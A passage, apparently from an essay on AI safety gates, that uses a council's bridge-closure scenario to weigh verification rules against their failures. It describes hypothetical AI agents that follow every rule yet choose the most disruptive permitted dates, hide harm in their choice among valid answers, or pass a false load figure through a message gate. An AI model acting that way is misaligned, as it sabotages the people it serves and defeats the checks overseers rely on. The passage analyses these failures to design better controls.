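The council can reduce some of these failures by adding rules, as Koomullil suggested after unsafe actions passed a similar gate. It is harder to fix the case where the gate blocks the closure of a cracked bridge, because gates work best when blocking an action is safe. A robot can usually stop safely, but keeping a cracked bridge open can be dangerous, as can refusing to answer a patient with chest pain. The council could let an engineer override the gate, but this would help only if an engineer is available when the crack appears.

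An agent that obeys every rule can still choose the ten most disruptive dates the gate allows. In a reply to critics, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one in cases where an AI might hide something harmful in its choice of answer. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. But a closure schedule usually has many acceptable versions, so the council would first have to define the best one.

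The false statement about 250 kilonewtons is the hardest to stop. A gate for messages could block every number that doesn't appear in the inspection report, but it would also block correctly calculated numbers and would pass any mistake in the report. To block only false statements, it would need an accurate figure for how much the deck can hold.
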